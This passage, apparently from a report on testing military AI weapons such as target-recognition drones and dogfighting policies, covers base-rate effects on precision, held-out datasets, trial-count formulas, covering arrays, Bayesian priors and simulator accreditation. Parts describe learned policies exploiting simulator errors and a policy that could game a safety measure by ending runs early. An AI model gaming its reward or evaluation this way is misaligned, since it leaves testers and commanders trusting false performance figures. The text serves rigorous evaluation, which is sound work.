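9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 8.7%

More than ten of the model's reports are wrong for each one that is right. An operator who checks every report must go through about 109 to find nine or ten tanks, and may start approving reports without looking closely. If the drone attacks whatever it reports, it will hit about 100 harmless objects and kill many people. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the model could raise only about one false alarm per 9,500 harmless objects. Even that rate is far above the limit of one in a million that followed from the officials' earlier choice.

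The cause is the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the drone examines. Testers can easily hide the problem by accident. If they assemble a test set of 500 targets and 500 harmless objects, the same model makes 475 true and 5 false detections, so its precision is 99%. A program office should therefore ask what base rate a reported precision assumes, and recalculate the precision for the base rate it expects in the field.

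Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is an even worse guide. The drone's model is about 99.0% accurate on the 10,000 objects, while a useless model that never reports a target would be 99.9% accurate.

Developers can usually trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the model reports a target. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more missed tanks. Some developers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which treats them as equally important. A model with 95% precision and 60% recall gets the same F1 score, about 0.74, as a model with 60% precision and 95% recall. The first model misses four in ten tanks, while four in ten of the second model's reports are wrong. The Department of Defense points out that decision makers usually prefer one such model to the other, and wants testers to ask the people who will use the system which error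 matters more.

### Four datasets and who holds them

Precision and recall also depend on which images the testers use. A model may do well on images it trained on because its weights fit those images' peculiarities. The Department of Defense therefore distinguishes four datasets in its manual.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the model's weights | The developer, with access for testers |
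| Validation | Checking progress during training and choosing settings such as the number of layers | The developer, with access for testers |
| Test | Assessing the model once training is complete | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance on data new to the model and its developers | Testers, who withhold it from developers |

The program manager works with the test organisations to appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to build and maintain the test data. The manual is loosely worded about which test data developers may see. One paragraph tells testers to share the test set with developers, but another tells testers to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The second paragraph presumably means the set reserved for independent testing.

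Testers need to see the developers' data to confirm that none of it appears in the independent set, but developers must not see the testers' data. A company may regard its training images as a trade secret, so the program office should secure the testers' access in the contract. The office will have much less leverage once the company has built the model.

The test set becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 models, each of which would find 90% of targets in the field, and test them all on the same 200 images of targets. If the models err independently, the best one will score about 94% on average, by luck. The developers pick that model and report its score, but it will still find only 90% of targets in the field. Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the gap between the two figures would usually be smaller.

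Reusing the test set with a single model has a similar effect. Each time developers check the score and change something, they keep the changes that happen to suit those particular images. The Department of Defense allows repeated training until the model reaches its required performance. This is normal engineering, but the passing score is then partly a product of the repetition. An independent set avoids this the first time it is used. If testers reuse it for release after release and tell the developers each result, it gradually becomes another shared test set. Under the manual, the independent set grows over time, which helps if testers add enough new material.

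It is less clear how much reusing a test set matters in practice. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which researchers had compared models for years. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that reuse of the old set was not the main cause. This is reassuring about reuse, but it is worrying that accuracy fell so much on images chosen to resemble the originals.

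How testers divide the data may therefore matter more than how well they guard it. The Department of Defense says that developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, and that part of this can become the independent set. If they pick frames at random from a video of one tank, almost identical frames will end up in both the training and test data. Even if the developers never see the test frames, the model will have been trained on images of the same tank on the same afternoon. It would be better to hold back all the data from some locations, seasons and vehicles. This fits the manual's requirement that the independent set include examples unlike the training data.

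### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

A recogniser learns whatever separates the labelled images, which may not be what a person would look for. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that might stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, because that was enough to pick out the stop signs in its training data. A recogniser whose training images showed tanks only on a desert range could rely on the colour of the sand. It would pass a test on other images from that range but fail in a forest.

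Armed forces publish few measurements of the size of this loss. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in imagery, did so about 60% of the time, and roughly 30% in snow. Developers have presumably retrained the models since, so these figures may not reflect Maven's performance today, but they show that snow could halve a fielded system's success rate. In 2025, Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, still described AI algorithms as "often surprisingly brittle".

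The Department of Defense suggests two ways to check whether a test set is varied enough. Testers can measure how much it differs from the training set, and they can look for combinations of features that occur in the field but not in the data. The second check is easy to overlook because a dataset may contain plenty of snow and plenty of tanks under camouflage nets, but no netted tank in snow. A change of sensor calls for the same checks, because a new infrared camera alters every image. Testers should report results for each of these conditions separately, including those with too few images to support firm conclusions.

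### Held-out tests for a learned policy

A learned policy's actions determine what it sees next, whereas a recogniser's answer has no effect on the next test image. If the policy turns left at the start of a dogfight, the fight unfolds differently than if it had turned right. Testers therefore can't prepare a fixed list of observations with the correct action beside each. They could replay a human pilot's flight and compare the policy's choices with the pilot's, but this would never show them the situations that the policy's own small errors lead to.

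Testers can hold out conditions that the policy doesn't control, such as starting positions, terrain, weather, equipment faults and the opponent. They set these conditions, run the policy and measure the outcome. Because the manual excludes reinforcement learning, they have to piece the details together from more general advice.

Policies memorise their training conditions. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karl Cobbe and colleagues (2019) used a simple platform game with unlimited computer-generated levels. They trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones. The agents did better on the training levels, even when they had trained on 16,000 of them. A developer who tests a policy only in its training scenarios could therefore overstate its skill considerably.

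Testing on new starting positions drawn from the training range will reveal memorisation, but not whether the policy works outside that range. To learn that, testers need to hold out a whole region, such as fights that begin at very high altitude. But if the weapon will have to fight there, keeping those fights out of training makes it less effective. One compromise is to let developers train on every altitude and every kind of weather, and to hold out particular combinations of the two.

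Testers need to choose opponents with similar care. A policy that has fought the same few opponents may have learned their habits, such as always breaking to the right when someone gets behind them. If testers retrain one of those opponents from a different random start, the new version may well have the same habits. An opponent built by another team using another method is a stronger test, and so is a human pilot. None of these is a substitute for an enemy who studies the policy and tries to deceive it.

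The Department of Defense recommends several practices in its 2025 guidebook that fit this purpose:

- **Independent simulation.** The government should own simulation tools that are separate from the developer's. If both sides used the same simulator, a policy that exploited one of its errors would do equally well in training and in the test.
- **Automatic domain randomization.** Software varies the surroundings, the sensor noise and the limits of the aircraft's controls to produce many more scenarios than people could write. Developers use the same technique in training, so testers should choose their own ranges and keep them private.
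- **Boundary search.** Software looks for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour, and testers then examine those places more closely.
- **Testing in stages.** Testers run large batches of cheap simulations, discard the conditions in which the system plainly succeeds or fails, and spend their expensive, realistic tests on the rest.

Boundary search and staged testing are good at finding faults, but they don't measure how often a policy will fail in ordinary use. A policy that loses 30% of the fights a search program picked for being difficult will probably lose a smaller share in ordinary use. To estimate the failure rate, testers need a separate set of scenarios chosen to represent the mission. They should also stop testing with any scenario they give the developers for retraining, because the policy will have trained on it by the next test.

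Even a well-chosen set of scenarios may leave gaps, because the policy's actions determine which situations arise in each fight. A policy that tends to climb may finish a thousand test fights without coming near the ground. Testers should record which situations the policy reached, compare them with the operational space, and start some further fights at low altitude with the opponent already behind the aircraft.

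## Working out how many trials are enough

After choosing their scenarios, testers decide how many trials to run based on how reliable the weapon must be and how confident officials want to be that it meets that standard. A strict requirement usually calls for more trials than a program can afford, so testers also use methods that get more information from a small number of trials.

### The zero-failure formula

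Under the officials' limit of one wrong attack in 100 missions, the drone that searches a valley for tanks needs a reliability R of 0.99. If the trials are independent, a drone with a reliability of exactly R has probability R^n of completing n trials without a failure. A less reliable drone has a lower probability of doing so.

Testers choose n so that a drone that only just falls short would rarely produce a clean record. If they want confidence C, they allow such a drone a chance of at most 1 − C:

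R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the drone must complete 299 trials without a failure (−2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). To show 99.9% reliability, it must complete 2,995. The highest failure rate consistent with n trials without a failure is about 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

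The 95% describes the test procedure, which would pass a drone with less than 99% reliability at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular drone is at least 99% reliable.

Testers can also allow one failure. They then add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

R^n + n(1 − R)R^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C

Demonstrating 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes at least 473 trials if one failure is allowed, compared with 299 if none is. The extra trials are useful because the zero-failure test rejects many good weapons. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 missions, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials but only an 8% chance of failing more than once in 473.

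Testers must pick one of these plans before they start. Suppose they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 if they see one failure, and pass the drone if there are no more. A drone with exactly 99% reliability then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### What a program can afford

Few programs can fire 299 missiles to answer one question. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, wrote that the cost of testing fault-tolerant systems "rarely" lets testers use more than ten copies. They were writing about computer systems, which can run for a long time on a test bench, but a missile is destroyed when it is fired, so ten copies provide only ten shots.

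Ten shots without a failure show with 95% confidence only that a weapon's reliability is at least 74%. A program can get more trials by carrying the seeker under an aircraft's wing without launching the weapon, or by flying a cheap, reusable drone. But those trials leave out part of the attack, usually the end.

A contractor can make the same ten shots sound better by quoting a lower confidence level, since they show 79% reliability at 90% confidence but 93% at 50% confidence. According to a technical report by JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, any test result fits an infinite number of pairs of reliability and confidence. A requirement for "93% reliability" therefore means little unless it also states a confidence level.

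Testers need even more trials to tell whether a new version is better than the old one. *Physical AI* calculates that it takes about 356 independent trials of each policy to reliably distinguish one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation works if the system stays the same throughout, the trials are independent, and testers sample conditions in the same proportions as they will occur in real use. Learned policies make all three assumptions somewhat harder to satisfy.

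Counting trials together assumes that the policy stays the same throughout, which is true of a policy with frozen weights until someone retrains it. If testers find a failure on trial 200 and the developers retrain the policy to fix it, the 199 earlier successes belong to a different policy, and a strict count starts again from zero.

Independent trials are harder to achieve. Some failures of a conventional missile come from differences between rounds, such as a bad weld or a weak battery, so each new round gives testers another chance to see them. But every copy of a learned policy has the same weights, so if the policy mistakes a certain bus for a tank in low sun, every drone that encounters that bus in that light will probably make the same mistake. Testing more drones in the same place on the same afternoon adds little evidence, because the useful variation between trials comes from the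 conditions.

Trials on a range share a crew, a day's weather and a set of targets, so their results are correlated. Suppose testers fly 300 sorties, ten a day for 30 days, and the correlation between the results of any two sorties on the same day is 0.2. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 107 independent sorties. If none fails, they show a reliability of roughly 97%, rather than the 99% that 300 independent sorties would show. Image tests have the same problem. A drone that examines 10,000 objects per mission will examine three million in 300 missions. That would be enough to show an error rate of one in a million per object if the objects were independent, but objects in the same valley on the same morning are far from independent.

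The assumption that trial conditions match those in the field is the hardest to meet. A drone that never fails in clear weather but always fails in snow would pass 299 trials on a desert range, then fail 10% of its missions if one in ten took place in snow. Testers can reduce this risk for weather by using long-term records to estimate how often each condition will occur and running trials in those proportions. The conditions an enemy creates have no such fixed frequencies, because the enemy can choose whatever the policy handles worst.

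### Estimating performance between test points

Testers of conventional weapons need fewer trials partly because they can use each result to draw conclusions about performance under similar conditions. Suppose a missile misses by 2 metres at a range of 5 kilometres and by 4 metres at 10 kilometres. Engineers know from the aerodynamics and the guidance law that the miss distance can't change by more than 1 metre per kilometre of range. These two trials are then enough to establish that the missile will miss by at most 5.5 metres anywhere between those ranges, and it could miss by that much only at 8.5 kilometres.

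This reasoning depends on the limit of 1 metre per kilometre. Testers rarely have such a useful limit for a learned model, because of the abrupt changes described earlier. Engineers can calculate a limit on how fast a network's output changes by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. For a large network, the result is usually so high that it rules out almost nothing.

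Two trials that are close together on the test plan may also give the network very different inputs. A plan might list range, sun angle and haze, while the network receives an image with a million pixels. A five-degree change in sun angle can put glare across the target or remove its shadow. Interpolating between trials is most dangerous when the network's output is a choice, such as attack or don't attack, because the output can change between two test points at which the weapon behaved correctly. It is also dangerous when the training data doesn't include the conditions between two test points.

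Testers can still interpolate some results. They can fit a curve to most of their data, use it to predict the rest and see how large the errors are. If a dense set of simulated runs shows that fuel use rises smoothly with distance, they can reasonably interpolate fuel use even if a learned policy controls the weapon. They would have less reason to interpolate target selection.

### Designed experiments and covering arrays

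In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors at once in a pattern that lets them separate the effect of each. Department of Defense rules require programs to use such scientific test methods. If testers want to know how snow, camouflage nets, dusk and high speed affect the drone, two settings for each factor give 16 combinations, and they fly each one once. Eight of the flights have snow, and the other factors are balanced between those flights and the rest, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of snow. Testers can use the same 16 flights to measure the effects of nets, dusk and speed.

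Testers can reduce the number of flights further by flying only a carefully chosen half of the combinations. Eight flights are still enough to estimate the four separate effects if there are no three-way interactions. But testers can no longer distinguish the joint effect of snow and nets from that of dusk and speed. This makes the smaller design a poor choice for a learned recogniser, which may handle snow and nets well separately and fail when they occur together.

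These experiments are good at finding large, regular effects, especially on things testers can measure on a scale, such as miss distance. They are weaker when the result is only success or failure. Suppose the drone succeeded on all eight flights without snow and four of the eight with it. If snow made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Sixteen flights will also almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 flights.

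Combinatorial testing has a different aim, which is to make sure that testers have tried every small combination of settings at least once. They use a covering array, a table in which each row is a test. In a pairwise array, every pair of factors takes every pair of settings somewhere in the table. Nine tests are enough for four factors with three settings each, although there are 81 full combinations:

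| Test | Weather | Light | Concealment | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | None | Desert |
| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Net | Forest |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Trees | Town |
| 4 | Rain | Day | Net | Town |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Trees | Desert |
| 6 | Rain | Night | None | Forest |
| 7 | Snow | Day | Trees | Forest |
| 8 | Snow | Dusk | None | Town |
| 9 | Snow | Night | Net | Desert |

The savings grow quickly with more factors. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists a pairwise array for them with only 14 tests. The smallest array it lists that covers every combination of three factors has 45 tests, and the smallest for four factors has 159. Slightly smaller arrays may exist, since mathematicians have proved only that the pairwise array needs at least 13 tests. NIST, the US standards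 agency, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown.

Fourteen tests cost little and would expose a drone that always fails to see netted tanks in snow, but they might miss one that fails only with netted tanks in snow at dusk. Ten factors produce 3,240 three-way combinations of settings, and each test covers 120 of them, so 14 tests cover at most 52%. A single test can also miss an occasional failure, since a drone that fails 30% of the time in some combination will pass one test of that combination 70% of the time.

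Testers also have to reduce continuous conditions to a few settings. "Dusk" might mean one particular light level, and the array doesn't test the levels on either side of it. Testers also can't infer the failure rate in the field from 14 tests without a failure, because the array contains rare and common conditions in almost equal numbers.

### Stopping early and reusing earlier data

In a sequential test, testers check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They set the stopping rules in advance so that checking repeatedly doesn't raise the chance of passing a bad weapon. Sequential tests reduce the number of trials mainly by rejecting bad weapons quickly. A drone that fails one mission in ten will, on average, have its second failure on trial 20, so testers can conclude that it isn't 99% reliable without flying the other 279 trials.

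A sequential plan can't approve a good weapon much faster. Even if the weapon never fails, testers need at least 299 trials, because with fewer, a drone that is 99% reliable would have more than a 5% chance of a perfect record. Sequential tests save more when testers compare two policies. *Physical AI* describes a method for comparing robot policies in 10 to 50 trials. The method used up to 32% fewer trials without losing accuracy.

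Bayesian methods let testers count evidence from before the test. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it after each trial. If their prior makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, they need 298 trials without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is no more than 1%, one fewer than they would need without a prior.

A better-informed prior reduces the number of real missions further. Suppose the drone has already flown 2,000 simulated missions without a failure, and the testers decide that each counts as a tenth of a real one. They add 200 trials to the prior and need only 98 real missions. If they count each simulated mission as a twentieth, they need 198. If they treat simulated missions as equal to real ones, they need no real missions. The result depends on this discount, which is a judgement about how closely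 the simulator matches the world. Testers should therefore agree on it before they see the results of the real flights, and show officials how the number of missions required changes with other discounts.

Evidence from one kind of mission may not apply to another. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, calculated how many tests are needed for a system that must perform several types of task, assuming the types are independent. On this assumption, success on open roads isn't evidence about forests, so testers must test the system in both. This takes more trials, but it is a sensible precaution with a learned recogniser until testers have evidence that performance in one setting predicts performance in the other.

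### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures directly. In adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision avoidance systems, a second program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind gusts and sensor errors. It earns a reward when the system under test fails, and a larger one if the disturbances that caused the failure were likely. Over many runs it learns to produce plausible failures. The Department of Defense lists several tools for related searches, including one that plans adversarial scenarios for uncrewed vehicles.

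In a few thousand runs, a search can find a failure that random sampling might not find in millions. Engineers can then replay and study that failure. As with boundary search, though, the share of runs that end in failure is not the failure rate in the field.

Testers can correct for this if they know how much more often the search used each condition than it would occur in practice. Suppose snow and low sun occur together on one mission in 1,000. Testers simulate 1,000 missions, half of them with both conditions. The drone fails 100 times, always in snow and low sun. The raw failure rate is 10%, but the drone failed in 20% of the missions with snow and low sun, which occur together on only 0.1% of real missions, so the corrected estimate is 0.02%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

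The corrected figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it rests on only 500 missions in conditions other than snow and low sun. Zero failures in 500 trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, thirty times the estimate. The testers have learned much more about snow and low sun than about other conditions.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The policy may be robust, or the search program may have varied the wind for 10,000 runs when the weakness was in the camera. Testers can't estimate a failure rate from this result unless they correct for how the search chose its runs. Even then, the result provides no evidence about scenarios the search could never have chosen. A program office can test the search itself by planting a known fault in a copy of the policy and checking whether the search finds it.

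### The limits of black-box testing

All these methods treat the weapon as a black box, which testers judge by its inputs and outputs. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated the limits of this approach for software on which lives depend. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Engineers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

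They also examined whether engineers could predict a program's reliability by finding and fixing faults, plotting the improvement and extrapolating. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less safe for a learned policy, because retraining can add new faults while it removes old ones.

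Engineers also cannot multiply the failure rates of two redundant programs to find how often both will fail together. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, in which case two programs that each fail once in 10,000 runs would fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for assuming independence, even when separate teams write the programs. Two policies trained in the same simulator on similar rewards would probably share even more weaknesses.

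Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describing the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

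Most weapons don't need to be nearly that reliable. A missile that hits 95% of the time is useful. The limits matter for flight safety and for preventing attacks on the wrong people, particularly when an army buys in bulk. If 10,000 drones fly 100 missions each, an error rate of one in 100,000 missions still means about ten wrong attacks. Testers would need nearly 300,000 trials without an error to show that the error rate is that low.

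Computing power has changed part of the argument since 1993. With a million simulated copies running at once, the expected wait for a failure in Butler and Finelli's example would fall from over a million years to about 14 months. Recent work on reinforcement learning also uses fast simulation to run many trials. *ProbTest* (2025) presents a statistical test for programs that involve chance and tries it on agents trained on simple standard tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. Running each agent 100,000 times gave an estimate of its true failure rate. When that rate was above the permitted limit, the test detected the problem at least 99% of the time.

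*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) uses a limited number of runs of limited length to derive the probability that a learned controller keeps a system stable. A strict answer would require infinitely many runs of infinite length. The method could help with a policy that holds an aircraft level, but stability does not ensure that the aircraft attacks the right target.

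*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most closely fits a military tester's problem. It is meant for customers who receive a trained policy without access to its code or weights. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. Counting only safety violations would reward a policy that ended every run immediately. Each run starts from a fresh random state to keep the trials independent, and the results are used to calculate an exact upper limit on the failure rate. With no failures, the formula reduces to the one derived above.

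They repeat the calculation at many levels of sensor noise and control error, and approve the policy only at the levels where the upper limit is low enough. The resulting map is more useful to commanders than a single average, but each combination of levels needs its own trials. A grid of ten noise levels by ten control errors, with 299 runs in each cell, takes 29,900 runs. At 95% confidence, a policy that was slightly too unreliable in all 100 cells would still pass in about five of them by luck. Testers who want to rely on the whole map need a stricter limit for each cell, and so more runs.

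The procedure also puts a lower limit on the policy's average score. If scores range from 0 to 100, then with 300 runs the true average is at most about 7 points below the measured one, at 95% confidence. With ten runs, the margin is 39 points. In simulation, 300 runs are easy to do, but GS and colleagues add noise to an existing simulator, so any error in its physics is present in every run.

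## Accrediting a simulation in which the system was also trained

A program that can afford only 30 live flights may still run 100,000 simulated ones, so simulation often supplies most of the evidence about a learned weapon. This evidence is only as good as the simulator's match with the real world. The Pentagon checks that match through a formal procedure called verification, validation and accreditation. The procedure is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because developers usually train the policy in a simulator, where it tends to learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

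### From intended use to accreditation

*DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets the general rules for the Department of Defense's simulations. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) adds a procedure for simulations whose results will replace live data in operational or live-fire tests.

To accredit a simulator of one-against-one air combat for a fighter drone, the program first states the intended use, including the problem it wants to solve, how it will run the simulator and what kind of output it needs. "Estimating how often the drone hits the ground in fights that start above 10,000 feet, from 100,000 random starts" is specific enough, while "supporting the drone program" is too vague. The operational test agency then writes an accreditation plan, which sets the criteria the simulator must meet and how much uncertainty the agency will accept. The agency does this before seeing the results because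 it might otherwise be tempted to choose criteria that the simulator already met.

Verification checks whether the simulator matches its designers' description. If the designers specified that drag rises with the square of speed, engineers check that the code calculates it that way. This can reveal a programming error, but not whether the designers were right about drag.

Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The program lists the quantities it will compare, such as the drone's turn rate at a given speed or the delay between a command and the movement of a control surface. It also lists the conditions it will vary and any important ones it will leave out. Testers then fly the drone and simulate it under the same conditions. They must not validate the simulator with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. If engineers use 20 flights to correct the drag figures,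 testers need other flights to validate the corrected simulator.

Testers can't fly most enemy aircraft, so the simulated opponent is based largely on intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately.

The program must also estimate statistical uncertainty and systematic error. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as testers add runs. Adding runs does not reduce systematic error, such as a drag figure that is 5% too low.

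Finally, the operational test agency decides whether to accredit the simulator. Accreditation covers only the stated use, under the conditions for which the program has completed validation. For weapons on the oversight list, DOT&E reviews the plans and reports, and can let a program start the runs that count before the agency accredits the simulator. If no live data exist for some conditions, testers may use physical laws, a more detailed model or expert judgement instead, but the lack of data may prevent accreditation.

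DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes how problems with simulations delayed the start of an operational test of the Army's integrated air and missile defence system, which connects radars and launchers through a common network. The simulations were supposed to provide a realistic threat. The program couldn't fix all the problems, so the testers planned to repeat part of the simulated phase, and DOT&E postponed its judgement of the system's effectiveness until at least early 2026. DOT&E had recommended better simulation tools for the program in each of its three previous annual reports. These simulations had to represent aircraft and missiles, but nobody had trained a policy in them that might have learned to exploit their faults.

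### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Testers classify simulations by which parts are real. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) uses "live" for real people operating real systems, "virtual" for real people operating simulated systems, and "constructive" for simulated people operating simulated systems. Two pilots fighting in F-16s are live, a pilot in a cockpit simulator is virtual, and 100,000 dogfights inside a computer are constructive. Each definition has a real or simulated person operating the system, so a real drone flown by a learned policy doesn't quite fit any of them. Calling it live makes the most sense.

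Testers can mix the three. The Army's test command has run an event with live and virtual equipment at sites across the country, according to GAO. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which a real quadcopter chased a simulated one around an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. A motion capture system tracked the real drone 200 times a second, and a computer on the ground ran the policy and sent the drone its commands. The researchers had trained the policy in simulation and did not adjust it for the flight. Simulating the target let the drone "collide" with it without damage. The set-up tested whether the policy could control a real aircraft, but not whether it could find a target, because the computer already had both drones' positions.

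Developers usually replace simulated parts with real ones in stages. They run the policy as software with a simulated aircraft, then connect the aircraft's real computer to the simulation, and only then fly. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes this process for the X-62A, a modified F-16 that received its opponent's position from the opponent rather than from its own sensors. Working in stages helps engineers locate faults. If the policy wins in software but loses once it runs on the aircraft's computer, they can look first at timing and processing.

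### How a policy exploits its simulator

When engineers design a controller from theory and then test it in a simulator, some of the simulator's errors make the controller look better and others make it look worse. Reinforcement learning in the simulator instead selects behaviour that the errors make look better. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 manoeuvres, each of which would win 50% of real fights, and the simulator misjudges each win rate by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Training picks the manoeuvre with the highest simulated win rate, which will average between 62% and 63%, even though that manoeuvre still wins 50% of real fights.

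If testers use the simulator the system was trained in, they will find the same inflated win rate. More runs won't correct it, because the error is systematic. Engineers also tune conventional designs in simulators, but they try far fewer alternatives than a training program does, so they have fewer chances to pick one that scores well because of a simulator error.

Training can also lead the policy into conditions where nobody has checked the simulator. Validation flights are likely to cover mostly ordinary flying, since test crews have reason to avoid stalls and near-collisions. A policy learns to avoid them only if they reduce its reward. If the simulator wrongly lets the aircraft turn tightly at very low speed, the policy may learn to fight at that speed, where testers have little or no flight data to reveal the error.

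*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) documents both problems in a four-legged walking robot. The simulators were neural networks that had learned from recordings how the robot moves. They accurately predicted recordings held back from training, but policies trained inside them were useless. In the simulators built from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In physics, outside the learned simulators, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

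Much of this is due to the recordings, which contained 10,000 rows of data and no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when given the true sequence of movements before a fall, these simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies had also moved far outside the recorded conditions, with simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy from the simulator's original developers.

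A simulator learned from so little data is an extreme case, and most flight simulators rest on known physics. But the validation failed in a way that could also happen with a weapon. The held-out recordings showed the same flawless walking as the training recordings, so a good score on them was no evidence about falls. A flight simulator validated only on uneventful flights would have the same weakness. The Department of Defense forbids validating a simulator with its own training data, but that rule would not have prevented this failure. The rule also doesn't address whether the weapon's policy was trained in the same simulator that testers are using.

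Some simulator errors make the task harder for the policy. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an aircraft that intercepted targets in real flight even though its training simulator had a bug. The code mixed up acceleration relative to the ground with acceleration relative to the aircraft, which created a false force that opposed the aircraft whenever it turned. The policy had learned to fly against this force, and its simulated performance fell only slightly after the researchers fixed the bug. This is encouraging for anyone who has to train in an imperfect simulator. But the researchers found the bug only after the successful flights, so testers can't treat a good result in the air as proof that the simulator is correct.

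### What 100,000 simulated fights and 30 real ones can show

Suppose the fighter drone fails in 100 of 100,000 simulated engagements. Its simulated failure rate p is 0.1%, and the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.001 × 0.999 / 100,000) ≈ 0.01 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from about 0.08% to 0.12%. Testers then fly 30 live engagements without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, this excludes only failure rates above about 9.5%, again at 95% confidence. The live flights are consistent with the simulated figure, but also with rates up to 95 times higher:

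| True failure rate | Chance of 30 flights without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 9.5% | 5% |

The interval of 0.08% to 0.12% reflects only how precisely the testers know the failure rate inside the simulator. Running ten million engagements would narrow it to between 0.098% and 0.102% but would add no information about the real drone. A briefing that puts the interval next to the 30 successful flights could easily lead officials to believe that the flights confirm the simulated rate, and that there is strong evidence the drone fails about once in 1,000 engagements.

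Suppose the simulator leaves out the turbulent air behind an opponent's aircraft, and suppose the drone flies through this wake in 2% of real fights and loses control in half of those. This adds 1 percentage point to its failure rate, making the rate about eleven times the simulated figure. No number of simulated fights would reveal the problem, and there is about a 72% chance that 30 live flights would produce no failures.

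Live flights are more useful for checking the simulator's physics than for counting failures. Each flight produces thousands of measurements of speed, turn rate and control delay. If the simulator predicts a turn rate of 14 degrees per second and the drone repeatedly reaches only 12, a few flights are enough to expose the error. Engineers can then correct it and measure how much the correction changes the simulated failure rate. They still can't find an effect such as the wake unless some of the flights encounter it.

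### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Researchers have measured the gap for some simpler systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several controllers for an uncrewed aircraft in simulation and in real experiments. It used an error measure that multiplies the size of each error by the time that has passed, so errors that linger count for more:

ITAE = ∫ t |e(t)| dt

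This measure was 35 to 60% higher in the experiments than in simulation for all the controllers, though they all eventually settled on the commanded value. That may be good enough for a drone inspecting a bridge, but an aircraft in a dogfight may have its opponent in its sights for only a second or two, so a slower or less steady response could make it miss its chance to fire.

A change within a simulator can have a much larger effect. *BVR Sim* (2026) trained a policy to choose tactics for a simulated F-16, while a separate controller carried out its choices. It then tested the policy, without further training, on four other simulated aircraft. The policy won 45.5% of its fights when each aircraft had a controller tuned for it, but only 13.2% when they all used the F-16's settings. With 960 fights per aircraft, chance can't explain the difference. An error in the simulated flight controls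 could therefore greatly change the result of a combat test, even with the same policy.

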